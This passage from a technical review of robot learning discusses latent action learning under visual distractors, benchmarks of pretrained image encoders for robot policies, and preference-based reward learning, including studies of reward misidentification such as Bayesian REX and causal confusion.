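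Suppose the code is a single number, the arm's movement changes the image with a variance of 1, and the person's movement changes different pixels with a variance of 4. Encoding the arm's movement leaves an error of 4 and encoding the person's leaves an error of 1, so training produces a code for the person's movement. The later stages would then use that code as the robot's action.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in numerical simulations where each observation had 128 numbers, and the robot's action and the other agents' actions had eight each. The code recorded the robot's action first when the changes caused by the other agents were half as large as the robot's. When those changes were twice as large, the code recorded the other agents' actions first, and codes of every length included them. Independent noise in every number, like camera sensor noise, did little harm.

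Expert recordings can be a poor source of codes. In catcher, an expert always moves towards the fruit, so a forward model could predict the paddle's move from the first frame without a code. In the simulations, the more predictable the policy was, the less information the codes contained about the actions. Inverse dynamics with known actions avoids this problem because the action itself is the target.

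### Moving backgrounds in simulation

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested neural networks on four simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a walker, a hopper and a humanoid. Videos played in the background, the camera shook and the bodies changed colour. For each body, the researchers recorded 5,000 runs by an expert and revealed the actions in at most 128 of them, or about 2.5%. A score of 1 means the final policy did as well as behaviour cloning with all the actions.

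LAPO did worse than simply copying the few labelled runs. It also did worse than training an inverse model on those runs and using it to label the rest. The researchers then changed LAPO in several ways and called the result LAOM:

- The two frames could be up to ten steps apart, as in the multi-step methods of Lamb and colleagues. This alone doubled the accuracy with which a linear probe could read the true actions from the codes.
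- The codes grew from 128 to 8,192 numbers, without quantization, which made the probe another 2.5 times as accurate.
- The forward model predicted features instead of pixels, and the training images had random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective.

Together, these changes reduced the probe's error to about an eighth, but the policy's score at most doubled and was only slightly better than the score from copying the labelled runs. The enlarged codes contained the background as well as the actions, and the policy had to learn to predict both.

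Using the labels earlier helped most. Previously, the labelled runs had only trained the decoder at the end. When Nikulin and colleagues also trained the codes to predict the true actions in those runs, the average score rose to 0.44. They report a more than fourfold improvement with no additional labels. With the labels, the codes could also be much smaller. Reducing them from 8,192 to 64 numbers lowered performance by 16%, compared with 63% without the labels.

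In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labelling 1% of the steps was enough for the code to record the robot's action despite strong interference. The simulations used a linear model and artificial data, and the proof covers only the case where the labels have unlimited weight and the two kinds of change don't overlap. *LAFP* (2026) cites several studies in which labels for around 10% of the data improved imitation significantly. The share needed probably depends on how much else is moving and whether the labelled recordings resemble the others.

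Nobody can label videos of people with robot commands, so the labels must come from a different body. When Nikulin and colleagues pretrained on three bodies and used labels from a fourth, the final policy did no better than one trained only on those labels. They call this slightly concerning. LAPA and LAPT-Scale succeeded with videos of people, which shows that transfer between bodies can work, but those systems are much larger and their data differ in many ways. Nikulin and colleagues suggest using tracked hand movements as labels in place of robot commands.

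### Changing what the model predicts

A code can also record what the next frame looks like instead of what changed. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested LAPA for this with pairs of recordings that showed the same movement by different-looking robots. The inverse model received a first frame with one robot and a second frame with the other. The forward model received the code and the first frame, so it should have drawn the first robot in its new position, but it drew something closer to the second robot.

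Nikulin and colleagues had seen no sign of such copying in their experiments and thought it unlikely with large images. LAPA quantizes its codes, which is supposed to prevent copying, so a small code evidently does not fully prevent it.

Predicting features instead of pixels could help with copying and with moving backgrounds. Lee and colleagues show that the average squared disturbance from irrelevant changes is at most the probability of such a change times the largest squared difference it can make to the observation. The designer can't stop people from walking past, but can reduce the second factor by choosing an encoder whose features change less when they do. If someone moves in half of the steps and changes the pixels by up to 4 units, the limit is 0.5 × 4² = 8. If the features change by at most 0.4, the limit is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. This helps only if the features still respond to the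 robot.

*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven versions of the method on three sets of simulated tasks. In the table below, optical flow is an estimate of how each part of the image moves.

| What the codes have to explain | Average success |
|---|---|
| The next frame (LAPO) | 73.3% |
| The change in DINO features | 72.8% |
| The next frame, with the change in features as input (CoMo) | 71.7% |
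| The change in pixels | 69.7% |
| The next frame and the optical flow (LAOF) | 69.1% |
| Optical flow alone, better of two versions | 64.3% |

The original LAPO performed slightly better than the alternatives, although features worked better than pixels when the model had to account for only the change. These tasks mostly involve robot arms at tables, so the ranking could differ in videos with people in the background. LAOF, for example, is designed for cases with distractors and very few labels.

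The same comparison complicates Nikulin and colleagues' advice against quantization. When the robot started from unfamiliar positions, policies pretrained with quantized codes succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, compared with 44.5% for unrestricted codes. On the other two sets of tasks, quantization made no difference or slightly reduced success. Bu and colleagues also found that the forward model's error predicted the robot's later success more reliably than a probe's accuracy at reading actions from the codes, though neither measure was precise enough to identify the best model.

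Another proposal is to divide the image into objects first, so that the model can infer codes for the arm and the mug separately from the person behind them. *From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (2026) lists such object-centred inputs, pretrained features and language among the responses to pixel reconstruction. None of the seven versions that Bu and colleagues compared uses object-centred inputs, so their ranking doesn't show how well these inputs work. Even if the image is divided perfectly, somebody has to decide which objects the code should describe. A written instruction could help, and UniVLA, one of LAPA's successors, uses instructions to steer its codes towards the task.

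### What stays in the encoder

Nikulin and colleagues also trained decoders to reconstruct the images from the encoders' features. After latent action training, the decoders could reconstruct the background videos, even when the training had included some true actions. After training on multi-step inverse dynamics with true actions, the background and the body's colour were missing from the reconstructions. They conclude that latent action learning is not a viable way to train an encoder when there are distractors, and they name DynaMo as an example of a method that uses it for this purpose.

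They drew this conclusion from the redrawn images and didn't train policies on the frozen features. Cui and colleagues did train policies but acknowledge that DynaMo needs more testing outside the laboratory. Neither group measured how much a moving background reduces the success of a policy built on DynaMo's features.

Features that retain the background could also be useful to the person with the mug. An encoder that ignores everything the arm doesn't control may fail to represent the laptop, or a child approaching the table while the arm is carrying hot coffee. True actions can teach a model to separate the arm's movement from the child's, but they don't indicate whether the arm should slow down when the child comes near.

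## Comparing ready-made image encoders on robot tasks

Robot builders increasingly download an encoder already trained on photographs or videos instead of training one for each robot. Comparing encoders properly requires training a policy on each one and running the robot many times. Dong and colleagues tested nine encoders on simulated robots and looked for a quicker way to choose.

They froze each encoder and trained policies on its features with 50 demonstrations per task. Meta-World has 50 tasks for an arm at a table, with cartoonish graphics. RoboCasa has 24 tasks in realistic kitchens, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove. SimplerEnv imitates two real robot set-ups, with six tasks for a Google robot and four for a smaller arm called WidowX. The table gives average success rates for RoboCasa and SimplerEnv, calculated from the results for each task:

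| Encoder | How it was trained | RoboCasa | Google robot | WidowX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet labels | 30.4% | 23.7% | 14.0% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 27.0% | 21.5% | 16.0% |
| MoCo v3 | Matching altered copies, ImageNet | 28.0% | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| DINOv1 | Matching different crops, ImageNet | 32.0% | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | Rebuilding hidden patches, ImageNet | 29.2% | 30.0% | 3.5% |
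| DINOv2 | Matching crops, 142 million images | 30.8% | 28.2% | 8.5% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 26.5% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| R3M | Frame order and descriptions, videos of people | 27.9% | 36.3% | 22.8% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 28.6% | 32.3% | 15.5% |

No encoder was best on every benchmark. R3M led on both SimplerEnv robots, but on the Google robot it was only half a point ahead of MoCo v3. DINOv1 led in RoboCasa, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its ability to locate objects. In Meta-World, the ViT trained on ImageNet labels reached 65.0%, just ahead of ResNet-18 at 62.9% and the masked autoencoder at 62.6%. CLIP reached only 56.2% there, perhaps because the graphics look unlike the photographs it learned from.

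Success rates also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With Stable Diffusion's features, the Google robot closed a drawer in 88% of runs, the best result for that task, but picked up a drink can in only 16%. With MoCo v3, it closed the drawer in 62% of runs and picked up the can in 58%. In RoboCasa, no encoder succeeded in more than 8% of runs on any of the eight pick-and-place tasks. In a separate task, serving a mug of coffee, success ranged from 6% with R3M to 32% with ResNet-18.

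### Reading facts about the scene from the features

To predict which encoder would work best, Dong and colleagues tested how well linear models could recover the simulator's state from the frozen features. For each object, they averaged the features inside a box around it, and a linear layer predicted the object's position, orientation, shape and material from that average. Another linear layer predicted the lighting, the robot's joint angles and its gripper position from the average over the whole image.

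Each fact has its own kind of score, so the researchers rescale them before averaging. If r(m, a) is the score of encoder m on fact a, its final score is

S(m) = average over a of [r(m, a) − lowest r(a)] / [highest r(a) − lowest r(a)]

Suppose three encoders predict an object's position with errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. On a scale where the best encoder gets 1 and the worst gets 0, they score 1, 0.75 and 0 for position. The result depends on which encoders are compared, and it gives lighting as much weight as the object's position.

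Over the four sets of tasks, the correlation between the state test score and policy success averaged 0.753. The next best test, which trained a policy on five demonstrations per task and ran it five times on each, had an average correlation of 0.347. Accuracy at naming ImageNet objects, estimating depth and outlining objects had average correlations with policy success close to zero. The state test was also faster than the small policy test, taking 4 minutes instead of 78 for ResNet-18 in Meta-World.

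Running the small policy test many more times raised its correlation in Meta-World to 0.885, compared with 0.691 for the state test. The small policy test still did badly in the other environments, and it took about 600 minutes.

With nine encoders, a measured correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The test also failed clearly once, by overrating the masked autoencoder on WidowX. The autoencoder's features were the best for reading objects' positions and shapes, but that information had little to do with success there.

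To partly check the results outside simulation, Dong and colleagues trained a real arm to put a carrot on a plate and stack cubes, using five of the nine encoders. The scores from the simulated WidowX scenes correlated strongly with the arm's success. In a related test, replacing the simulator's facts with estimates from real images lowered the correlation from 0.711 to 0.532.

Dong and colleagues' "proxy task" is closer to a probe, because its answers come from a simulator instead of from the recordings themselves, and using it to choose an encoder doesn't change the features. People still chose the list of facts it tests, though Dong and colleagues argue that they didn't design the list by hand because they used all the variables the simulators provide. The simulators' designers chose those variables, and Dong and colleagues left out Meta-World's background objects and described each shape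 by the box around it. This list would include a mug's tilt but not how full it is.

The most useful facts also varied. Orientation and joint angles alone predicted success best in Meta-World, while position and shape did in RoboCasa.

### Training on the same facts

The researchers then used state prediction to shape the features. They fine-tuned five encoders in Meta-World with the loss

L = L_policy + λ · L_state

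where L_state is the error in predicting the facts and λ sets its weight. They also tried training on the facts first and then on the policy alone.

| Encoder | Policy only | Facts first, then policy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0.712 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.743 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 0.683 | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| CLIP | 0.765 | 0.788 | 0.801 |
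| DINOv2 | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.795 |

State prediction helped every encoder, and it helped more when it continued alongside policy training. One likely reason is that policy training on its own can discard what the encoder has just learned. The gain was largest for MoCo v3 and smallest for DINOv2, which was already the best. Unlike the proxy tasks, state prediction needs labelled recordings.

Fine-tuning also changed how the encoders ranked. In Meta-World, CLIP was 6 points behind the masked autoencoder with frozen features but 12 points ahead after fine-tuning on the policy alone.

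### Dividing the image into objects

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) compared encoders by how well policies using them performed when the scene changed. They were particularly interested in *slots*. Each slot is a set of features that describes one part of the image, ideally one object.

Their slot model starts with DINOv2's features for each patch of the image. It assigns the patches to ten slots by weight, so a patch that belongs mostly to one slot contributes little to the others. The model repeats this several times, updating each slot with the features of its patches. During training, a decoder rebuilds DINOv2's patch features from the slots. This is another reconstruction task, but it reconstructs features instead of pixels and needs no object labels.

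The researchers froze each encoder and trained policies on demonstrations. They then added unfamiliar objects or changed the textures or lighting. On a real Franka arm, they used four tasks, such as putting cans into a bin, with 50 demonstrations and 12 runs per condition for each task.

| Encoder | Sets of features per image | Meta-World, new objects | Meta-World, textures | Meta-World, lighting | Real arm, new objects | Real arm, textures |
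|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 196 | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Slots on DINOv2 | 10 | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| Slots, trained on robot recordings | 10 | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |
| Theia | 196 | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 49 | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| VC-1 | 1 | 6% | 0% | 23% | 3% | 2% |
| R3M | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Theia is trained to reproduce the features of several other encoders, and VC-1 is a masked autoencoder trained partly on first-person video. Before the scene changed, the ResNet did much better on the real arm, where it matched the best slot model's 56%.

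The first two rows are the most informative comparison because both use the same frozen DINOv2 network. Adding slots improved every result except the one for new objects in Meta-World. But the slots also reduced the number of feature sets from 196 to 10, which might help by itself. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, using a learned step to compress each camera image from 256 feature sets to 48 raised success from 83.2% to 97.0%.

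How the features are compressed also affects performance. When Liang and colleagues averaged DINOv2's patch features into a single vector per image, success on their RoboCasa tasks fell from 32.3% to 9.9%. R3M and VC-1 also supplied only one vector per image in the slot comparison, so their poor results there may have little to do with their training.

New objects caused problems because ten slots were too few to represent everything in a crowded scene separately. Features of an unfamiliar object then leaked into the slot for the gripper or the target. In Meta-World, increasing the number of slots to 20 raised success with new objects to 60%, but lowered it in familiar scenes from 76% to about 61%. Chapin and colleagues suggest that the extra slots split useful objects into parts, which made it harder for the policy to pick out the relevant information. The right number of slots would therefore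 depend on what is in the scene.

### Fitting a peg and a book

In *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026) compared features on two similar tasks that need much more precision. In the first, a simulated arm pushed a square peg into a hole with 3, 9 or 15 millimetres to spare. In the second, it pushed a book into a gap on a shelf that was 3.5 millimetres too narrow, so the arm had to force the neighbouring books apart. They also built a real version of the shelf.

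The researchers trained the baseline policy's encoder from scratch, using colour and depth images and a record of recent actions. They then added each kind of ready-made feature to this network without removing anything. This comparison measures what the features contribute beyond what the policy can learn from the demonstrations.

For the simulated jobs, they trained each policy on five random selections of demonstrations and tested it on 300 new arrangements. For the real shelf, they collected 288 demonstrations with six books and made 30 attempts with three others. The table gives the results relative to the baseline:

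| Added features | Simulated peg | Simulated book | Real book |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Not tested | No gain | Not tested |
| Theia | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Outline of the held object, estimated | No gain | Gain | Gain only with all 288 demonstrations |
| Contact information, estimated | No gain | Gain | No clear gain |
| Contact information, exact | Gain | Gain | Not available |

The contact maps showed where the held object touched its surroundings, how far apart the nearby surfaces were and which way they faced. Only the exact maps, taken from the simulator, improved on the baseline in every simulated test. The peg hides the edges of the hole from the camera during insertion, so a network has to estimate the contact from what remains visible. On the real shelf, estimated maps helped only when combined with the outlines.

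Small changes to a task could reverse the results. Kim and colleagues moved the camera so that it showed less of the gap, and they expected this to make outlines less useful. Exact outlines did become less useful, but estimated ones kept most of their advantage. The researchers suspect that the policy with exact outlines had come to depend too much on a view of the held book, and that errors in the estimated outlines prevented this.

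They also suggest that Theia's training on real photographs explains why it helped only on the real shelf. If so, comparisons in simulation could underrate such encoders. Dong and colleagues' check on a real arm gives some reason to trust simulation, but it covered only two tasks, neither of which needed a tight fit.

### Does the training task matter most?

Some researchers doubt that the choice of training task matters much. In 2022, two groups came to different conclusions about whether ready-made encoders help at all. According to *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion models in Robotic Control* (2025), Parisi and colleagues found that policies trained to copy demonstrations could do better with frozen encoders such as MoCo and CLIP than with encoders trained from scratch, and could even match policies given the exact state. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues,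 2022) then tested a small network trained from scratch on randomly altered images, and found it competitive with three frozen encoders, including R3M and the one from Parisi and colleagues, both in simulation and on a real robot.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that the frozen encoders performed poorly because the images they were trained on looked too different from the robot's. Fine-tuning reduced the problem. The DINOv2 results in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* fit this explanation, since that encoder beat random starting weights only when fine-tuned. Comparing frozen features with a from-scratch baseline can therefore make them look useless even when they are a good starting point for further training.

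Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023), in *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, argue that the choice of training images matters as much as the training method. No training method can teach an encoder about cups if its dataset contains none. They found that older collections such as ImageNet were surprisingly competitive with first-person video, and that the kind of images mattered more than their number.

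Most of the 2026 comparisons can't settle this because the encoders differ in several ways at once. R3M and DINOv2, for example, differ in training task, images and network design. A few results change only one thing:

| Comparison | Held constant | Changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, RoboCasa | ImageNet photographs, network design | Training task | 27.0% to 32.0% |
| Dong and colleagues, WidowX | ImageNet photographs, network design | Training task | 3.5% to 16.0% |
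| Liang and colleagues, RoboCasa | Training task, network design | Images (original masked autoencoder or VC-1) | 25.3% or 28.4% |
| Liang and colleagues, RoboTwin | Training task, network design | Images (original masked autoencoder or VC-1) | 26.7% or 25.1% |
| Chapin and colleagues, real arm | Training task, network design | Robot recordings used to train the slots | 26% to 56% |

The first two rows cover the ViT trained on labels, MoCo v3, DINOv1 and the masked autoencoder. With the photographs and network design held constant, the training task still made a difference, but how much it mattered and how the encoders ranked depended on the robot and the tasks it performed. The control is imperfect because different teams trained these encoders with their own settings, and the copy of DINOv1 that Dong and colleagues link to is a smaller network than the one they list. Brandfonbrener and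 colleagues better isolated the effect of the proxy task by training one network on the same demonstrations with each task.

The last row shows that data had a large effect. When Chapin and colleagues changed the robot recordings for their own slot model, success on the real arm more than doubled. Earlier work had suggested that data often matter less than the form of the features, which was partly why they chose encoders trained on different datasets. The best result came from combining three collections, which changed both the variety and the amount of data.

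The number of demonstrations used to train the policy can matter as much as the encoder. In Liang and colleagues' RoboCasa tests, going from 50 to 1,000 demonstrations per task raised success rates by 24 to 28 points for the encoders they tried. With 1,000 demonstrations, the gap between the best and worst of all 20 encoders was also 24 points. Adding demonstrations can also change how the encoders rank. On RoboTwin, SigLIP2, which learned to match images with text, overtook DINOv3 as demonstrations increased from 50 to 500.

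*Patch Policy* (2026) reports a more stable ranking among five frozen encoders, whose order stayed much the same across policy designs and, on average, across tasks. It recommends DINOv2 or WebSSL, an encoder trained without labels on images from the web. Liang and colleagues' results partly support this advice. DINOv2 came third of 20 on RoboCasa and fifth on RoboTwin, but on WidowX only the masked autoencoder did worse than it. A stable order is also easier to find among five encoders than among the 20 in Liang and colleagues' study, whose rankings on its two sets of tasks had a correlation of only 0.43.

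Liang and colleagues also looked for a quick test that would predict an encoder's success on robot tasks. One of the best was an inverse dynamics probe, which predicts actions from the frozen features of two images 16 steps apart. Dong and colleagues had found that a policy's error in predicting actions was a poor guide to success, but their policy had learned from only five demonstrations per task and didn't see the later image.

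Even the inverse dynamics test failed to identify the best encoder or predict how much each would gain from fine-tuning. On RoboTwin, frozen DINOv2 succeeded in 49.4% of runs, and frozen VGGT-Ω, a larger encoder designed to capture geometry, succeeded in 50.0%. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2 to 51.6% and VGGT-Ω to 76.1%.

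## Learning a person's reward from self-supervised features

The encoder comparisons measured how often robots completed their tasks, which reveals little about how a user wants the mug carried. VIP's reward is based on the distance to a goal image, so it hardly depends on the route either. Another approach is to learn the weight of each feature from a person's choices between behaviours.

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) to learn rewards for Atari games. The method trains an encoder largely on proxy tasks, freezes it, and then uses ranked demonstrations to find a weight for each feature.

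### Four proxy tasks and a ranking

The encoder turns four successive greyscale frames into 64 features. For each game, Brown and colleagues trained it on 12 demonstrations with four proxy tasks at once. The tasks were inverse dynamics, forward dynamics (predicting the next features, five steps in a row), a variational autoencoder, and temporal distance (estimating how many steps separate two moments of the same demonstration).

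The tasks are meant to complement one another. A network can solve inverse dynamics by tracking only the player's movement, as in catcher. Forward dynamics should add information about short-term changes in the surroundings, temporal distance about long-term progress, and reconstruction about the rest of the image.

The encoder was also trained on the rankings, so its features are only partly self-supervised. A fifth head had to identify which of two clips came from the higher-ranked demonstration.

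### A hundred thousand rewards in five minutes

The reward for a single moment is a weighted sum of its features. For a whole demonstration A, it is

R(A) = w · Φ_A

where w is the list of 64 weights and Φ_A is the sum of the features over all moments of A. The preference model is the one used in the SIRL experiments:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose there are two features, with sums of (3, 1) for A and (2, 2) for B. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) give rewards of 2.6 and 2.8, so the probability of preferring A is 45%. Weights of (0.8, 0.6) give 3.0 and 2.8, and the probability rises to 55%. If the demonstrator ranked A higher, the second weighting is more likely to be right.

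Twelve ranked demonstrations form 66 pairs, and many different weightings fit them. Bayesian REX therefore collects a large sample of weightings instead of choosing one. It starts from random weights, changes them slightly and multiplies the probabilities of the 66 rankings under the new weights. If the product rises, Bayesian REX moves to the new weights. If the product falls to 40% of its previous value, it moves with a probability of 40%. Over many steps, it visits each weighting about in proportion to the weighting's probability.

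Because the encoder is frozen, the program computes the 12 feature sums once and doesn't use the frames again. Each step then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and 66 comparisons. A laptop completed 100,000 steps in about five minutes. If the encoder's weights could also change, the program would have to run every frame through the network again at each step. An older method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, has to find the best policy for every candidate reward, which in these games takes more than ten hours per sample on a graphics card.

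### Scores in five games

Brown and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning on the learned reward, without access to the game score. They tried both the average of the sampled rewards and the most probable one. To find out what each kind of training contributed, they also trained encoders on the proxy tasks alone and on the rankings alone. The rankings still determined the final weights in every case. The table shows the better of the two policies:

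| Game | Best demonstration | Encoder trained on proxy tasks | Encoder trained on rankings | Encoder trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 180 | 4,276 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 367 | 410 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0 | 479 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 683 | 675 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 396 | 1,482 | 1,119 |

Both kinds of training produced a policy that beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Enduro, a racing game, the margin depended on the choice of reward, since the other policy scored only 135.

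The proxy tasks alone were not enough in three of the games. In Beam Rider, the resulting policy scored below the demonstrations' average of 686. Adding the proxy tasks to the rankings helped clearly in Beam Rider, slightly in Enduro and Seaquest, and not at all in the other two games. The features therefore depended heavily on the rankings. Brown and colleagues didn't test the four proxy tasks separately, so their results don't show which ones helped.

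### The policy that does nothing

A large sample of rewards makes it possible to check how far they agree about a policy. Brown and colleagues calculated each policy's total reward under every sampled weighting. They took the average as the prediction and the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. They then tested a policy that never presses a button, and compared it with one partly trained on the real game score:

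| Game | Policy | Average prediction | 5th percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Trained on the score | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the score | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Trained on the score | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

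In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. The learned reward gave this idle policy about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for the trained policy, but the idle policy lasted 34 times as long and so had a higher total. Better demonstrations had also tended to last longer, so the learned reward partly reflected survival time. The 5th percentile of the idle policy's total reward revealed the problem, because some of the weightings that fitted the rankings gave it a very low total.

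In Seaquest, the check failed, and the idle policy looked best by both measures. Adding one ranked demonstration of an idle player corrected this, lowering the average prediction to −321.7. In Breakout, the check wrongly flagged the policy trained on the learned reward. That policy scored 401 points, ten times as many as the one trained on the score, but its 5th percentile was −370.2, far below the idle policy's. It had reached layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the rankings provided little evidence about them. Ranking one game from each of these two policies fixed both estimates.

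The check can also miss a policy trained on the learned reward itself. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, such a policy had a higher 5th percentile than one trained on the real score (38.1 against 19.5), although it scored only 649 points compared with 2,135.

### What a game score can stand in for

Atari games are a convenient test because the real reward is known. In these games, the learned reward can also distinguish behaviours that look alike. One of the researchers played Beam Rider while pretending to fight, moving and firing but trying not to hit anything, and the learned reward was correctly lower for this than for a genuine but poor attempt.

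But the rankings in the main experiments came from the game score, so they were always consistent and about the same goal. Points also come from things that move or disappear, such as enemies and bricks, which several of the proxy tasks encourage an encoder to represent. The laptop on the table with the mug may stay still throughout a recording, and of the four tasks, only image reconstruction directly rewards an encoder for representing it. Brown and colleagues state that their safety estimates assume good features, and they leave detecting when a relevant feature is missing to later work.

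### A cup's tilt that the features leave out

Suppose the frozen features record the mug's height above the table but not its tilt. The user compares path A, with the mug upright, and path B, with the mug tilted. Both keep it 10 centimetres above the table at every moment, so their feature sums are equal. Whatever the weights are, R(A) = R(B), and

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (2 · exp(R(A))) = 0.5

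If the user chooses the upright path in 20 such comparisons, the probability of those answers is 0.5²⁰ under every weighting, so the program ends up with the same sample as before. As with any aliased states, replacing the weighted sum with a deep network wouldn't help.

The 5th percentile can't reveal the problem either. It depends on how much the sampled rewards differ, and here each one gives the two paths the same score. The only sign is that the user's answers are far more consistent than coin tosses, and someone would have to notice that.

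Answers about paths of different heights can make the learned reward worse. Suppose the upright paths in the comparisons happen to be 10 centimetres high and the tilted ones 20. A preference for low paths can then explain every answer, for example with a reward of −0.1 per centimetre. If the robot later has to choose between a 10-centimetre path with the mug tilted and a 20-centimetre path with it upright, the rewards are −1 and −2, and the model predicts a 73% chance that the user would choose the tilted mug.

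*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested learned reward models on a simulated robot that feeds a person. When the reward model received all the relevant information, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When the researchers removed the information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward model had put too much weight on the remaining information, including the spoon's position and some arm movements unrelated to the real reward.

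A robot trained on the real reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts even though its policy didn't receive the facts about the food. Features can therefore be good enough for a policy but inadequate for learning what the person wants.

### Rewards that follow the wrong cue

A learned reward can also go wrong when no information is missing. Tien and colleagues gave reward models all the necessary facts about three simulated tasks, along with 52,326 comparisons generated from the real reward:

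| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, so the distance to the mouth predicted the answers about as well as the signed difference in position, which becomes negative behind the head. The model learned the signed difference, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even past it. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

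In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned reward. It failed because it led the robot into situations unlike those in the comparisons. Preference accuracy, one of the three ways to test features, can miss this kind of error if the test pairs resemble the training pairs.

Adding a single fact, whether the robot had just completed a scratch, drastically improved performance on the scratching task, while more comparisons and larger models did not solve it. Removing irrelevant facts helped in the reaching task. Both results suggest that the choice of features matters even when a reward model could in principle learn everything it needs without that help. However, these models received exact facts from the simulator, not features from a proxy task.

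*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors reward confusion. Tien and colleagues distinguish them from goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns the wrong goal despite receiving the correct reward throughout training. In the usual version of CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. Reward models for text can fail in similar ways. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model was trained to pick the odd item out of lists from a single category, such as fruits. It did little better than chance on other categories, probably because it had learned to choose whatever was not a fruit.

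### Giving reasons as well as answers

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested whether a stated reason can prevent such errors. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. A reward model trained on images chose correctly in 83.3% of new comparisons with the same colours, but only 16.7% when the researchers swapped the colours. Chance was 50%, so the model had mostly learned to prefer red.

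Their method adds a sentence such as "the cube is larger" to each answer. A frozen language model turns the sentence into a direction ψ in feature space, and the program splits the features φ of a movement into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training then makes the first part explain the person's choice. The stricter version of the method also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the second part. With four tasks trained together, accuracy after the colour swap was 96.0%.

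Some of this gain came from combining tasks, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Training on all four tasks without reasons raised accuracy from 16.7% to 53.3%. In a version with two tasks and exact facts instead of images, the method still reached 78.3% when only a quarter of the answers came with a reason, compared with 54.0% for a model trained on one task without reasons.

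The researchers generated all the answers and reasons automatically, and real people's reasons may be less reliable. They also trained the encoder on the comparisons. If they had instead frozen an encoder that lacked information about size, a sentence about size could not have added it.

### Finding the gap before the robot does

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, train an encoder to predict how the state will change after an action, without using people's answers. They then freeze the encoder and fit a separate reward for each group of users with similar tastes. This protects the features from mistakes in the answers, and they report better results than with one shared policy or one policy per user. They acknowledge that nothing in the unlabelled recordings specifies which features to preserve. Their simulated robots only had to walk or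 run, so most of what a user might judge was the robot's own movement.

One way to look for a missing feature is to train a probe for it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. When the world model was trained only on colour images, the arm failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. When the model was also trained on infrared images, the arm never failed.

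A linear probe on the colour features removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for the infrared features. The colour probe was 87% accurate overall, but only 63% accurate when safe and unsafe moments counted equally, where guessing gives 50%. Using infrared images only during training also made the arm safer when it had just a colour camera, though more cautious.

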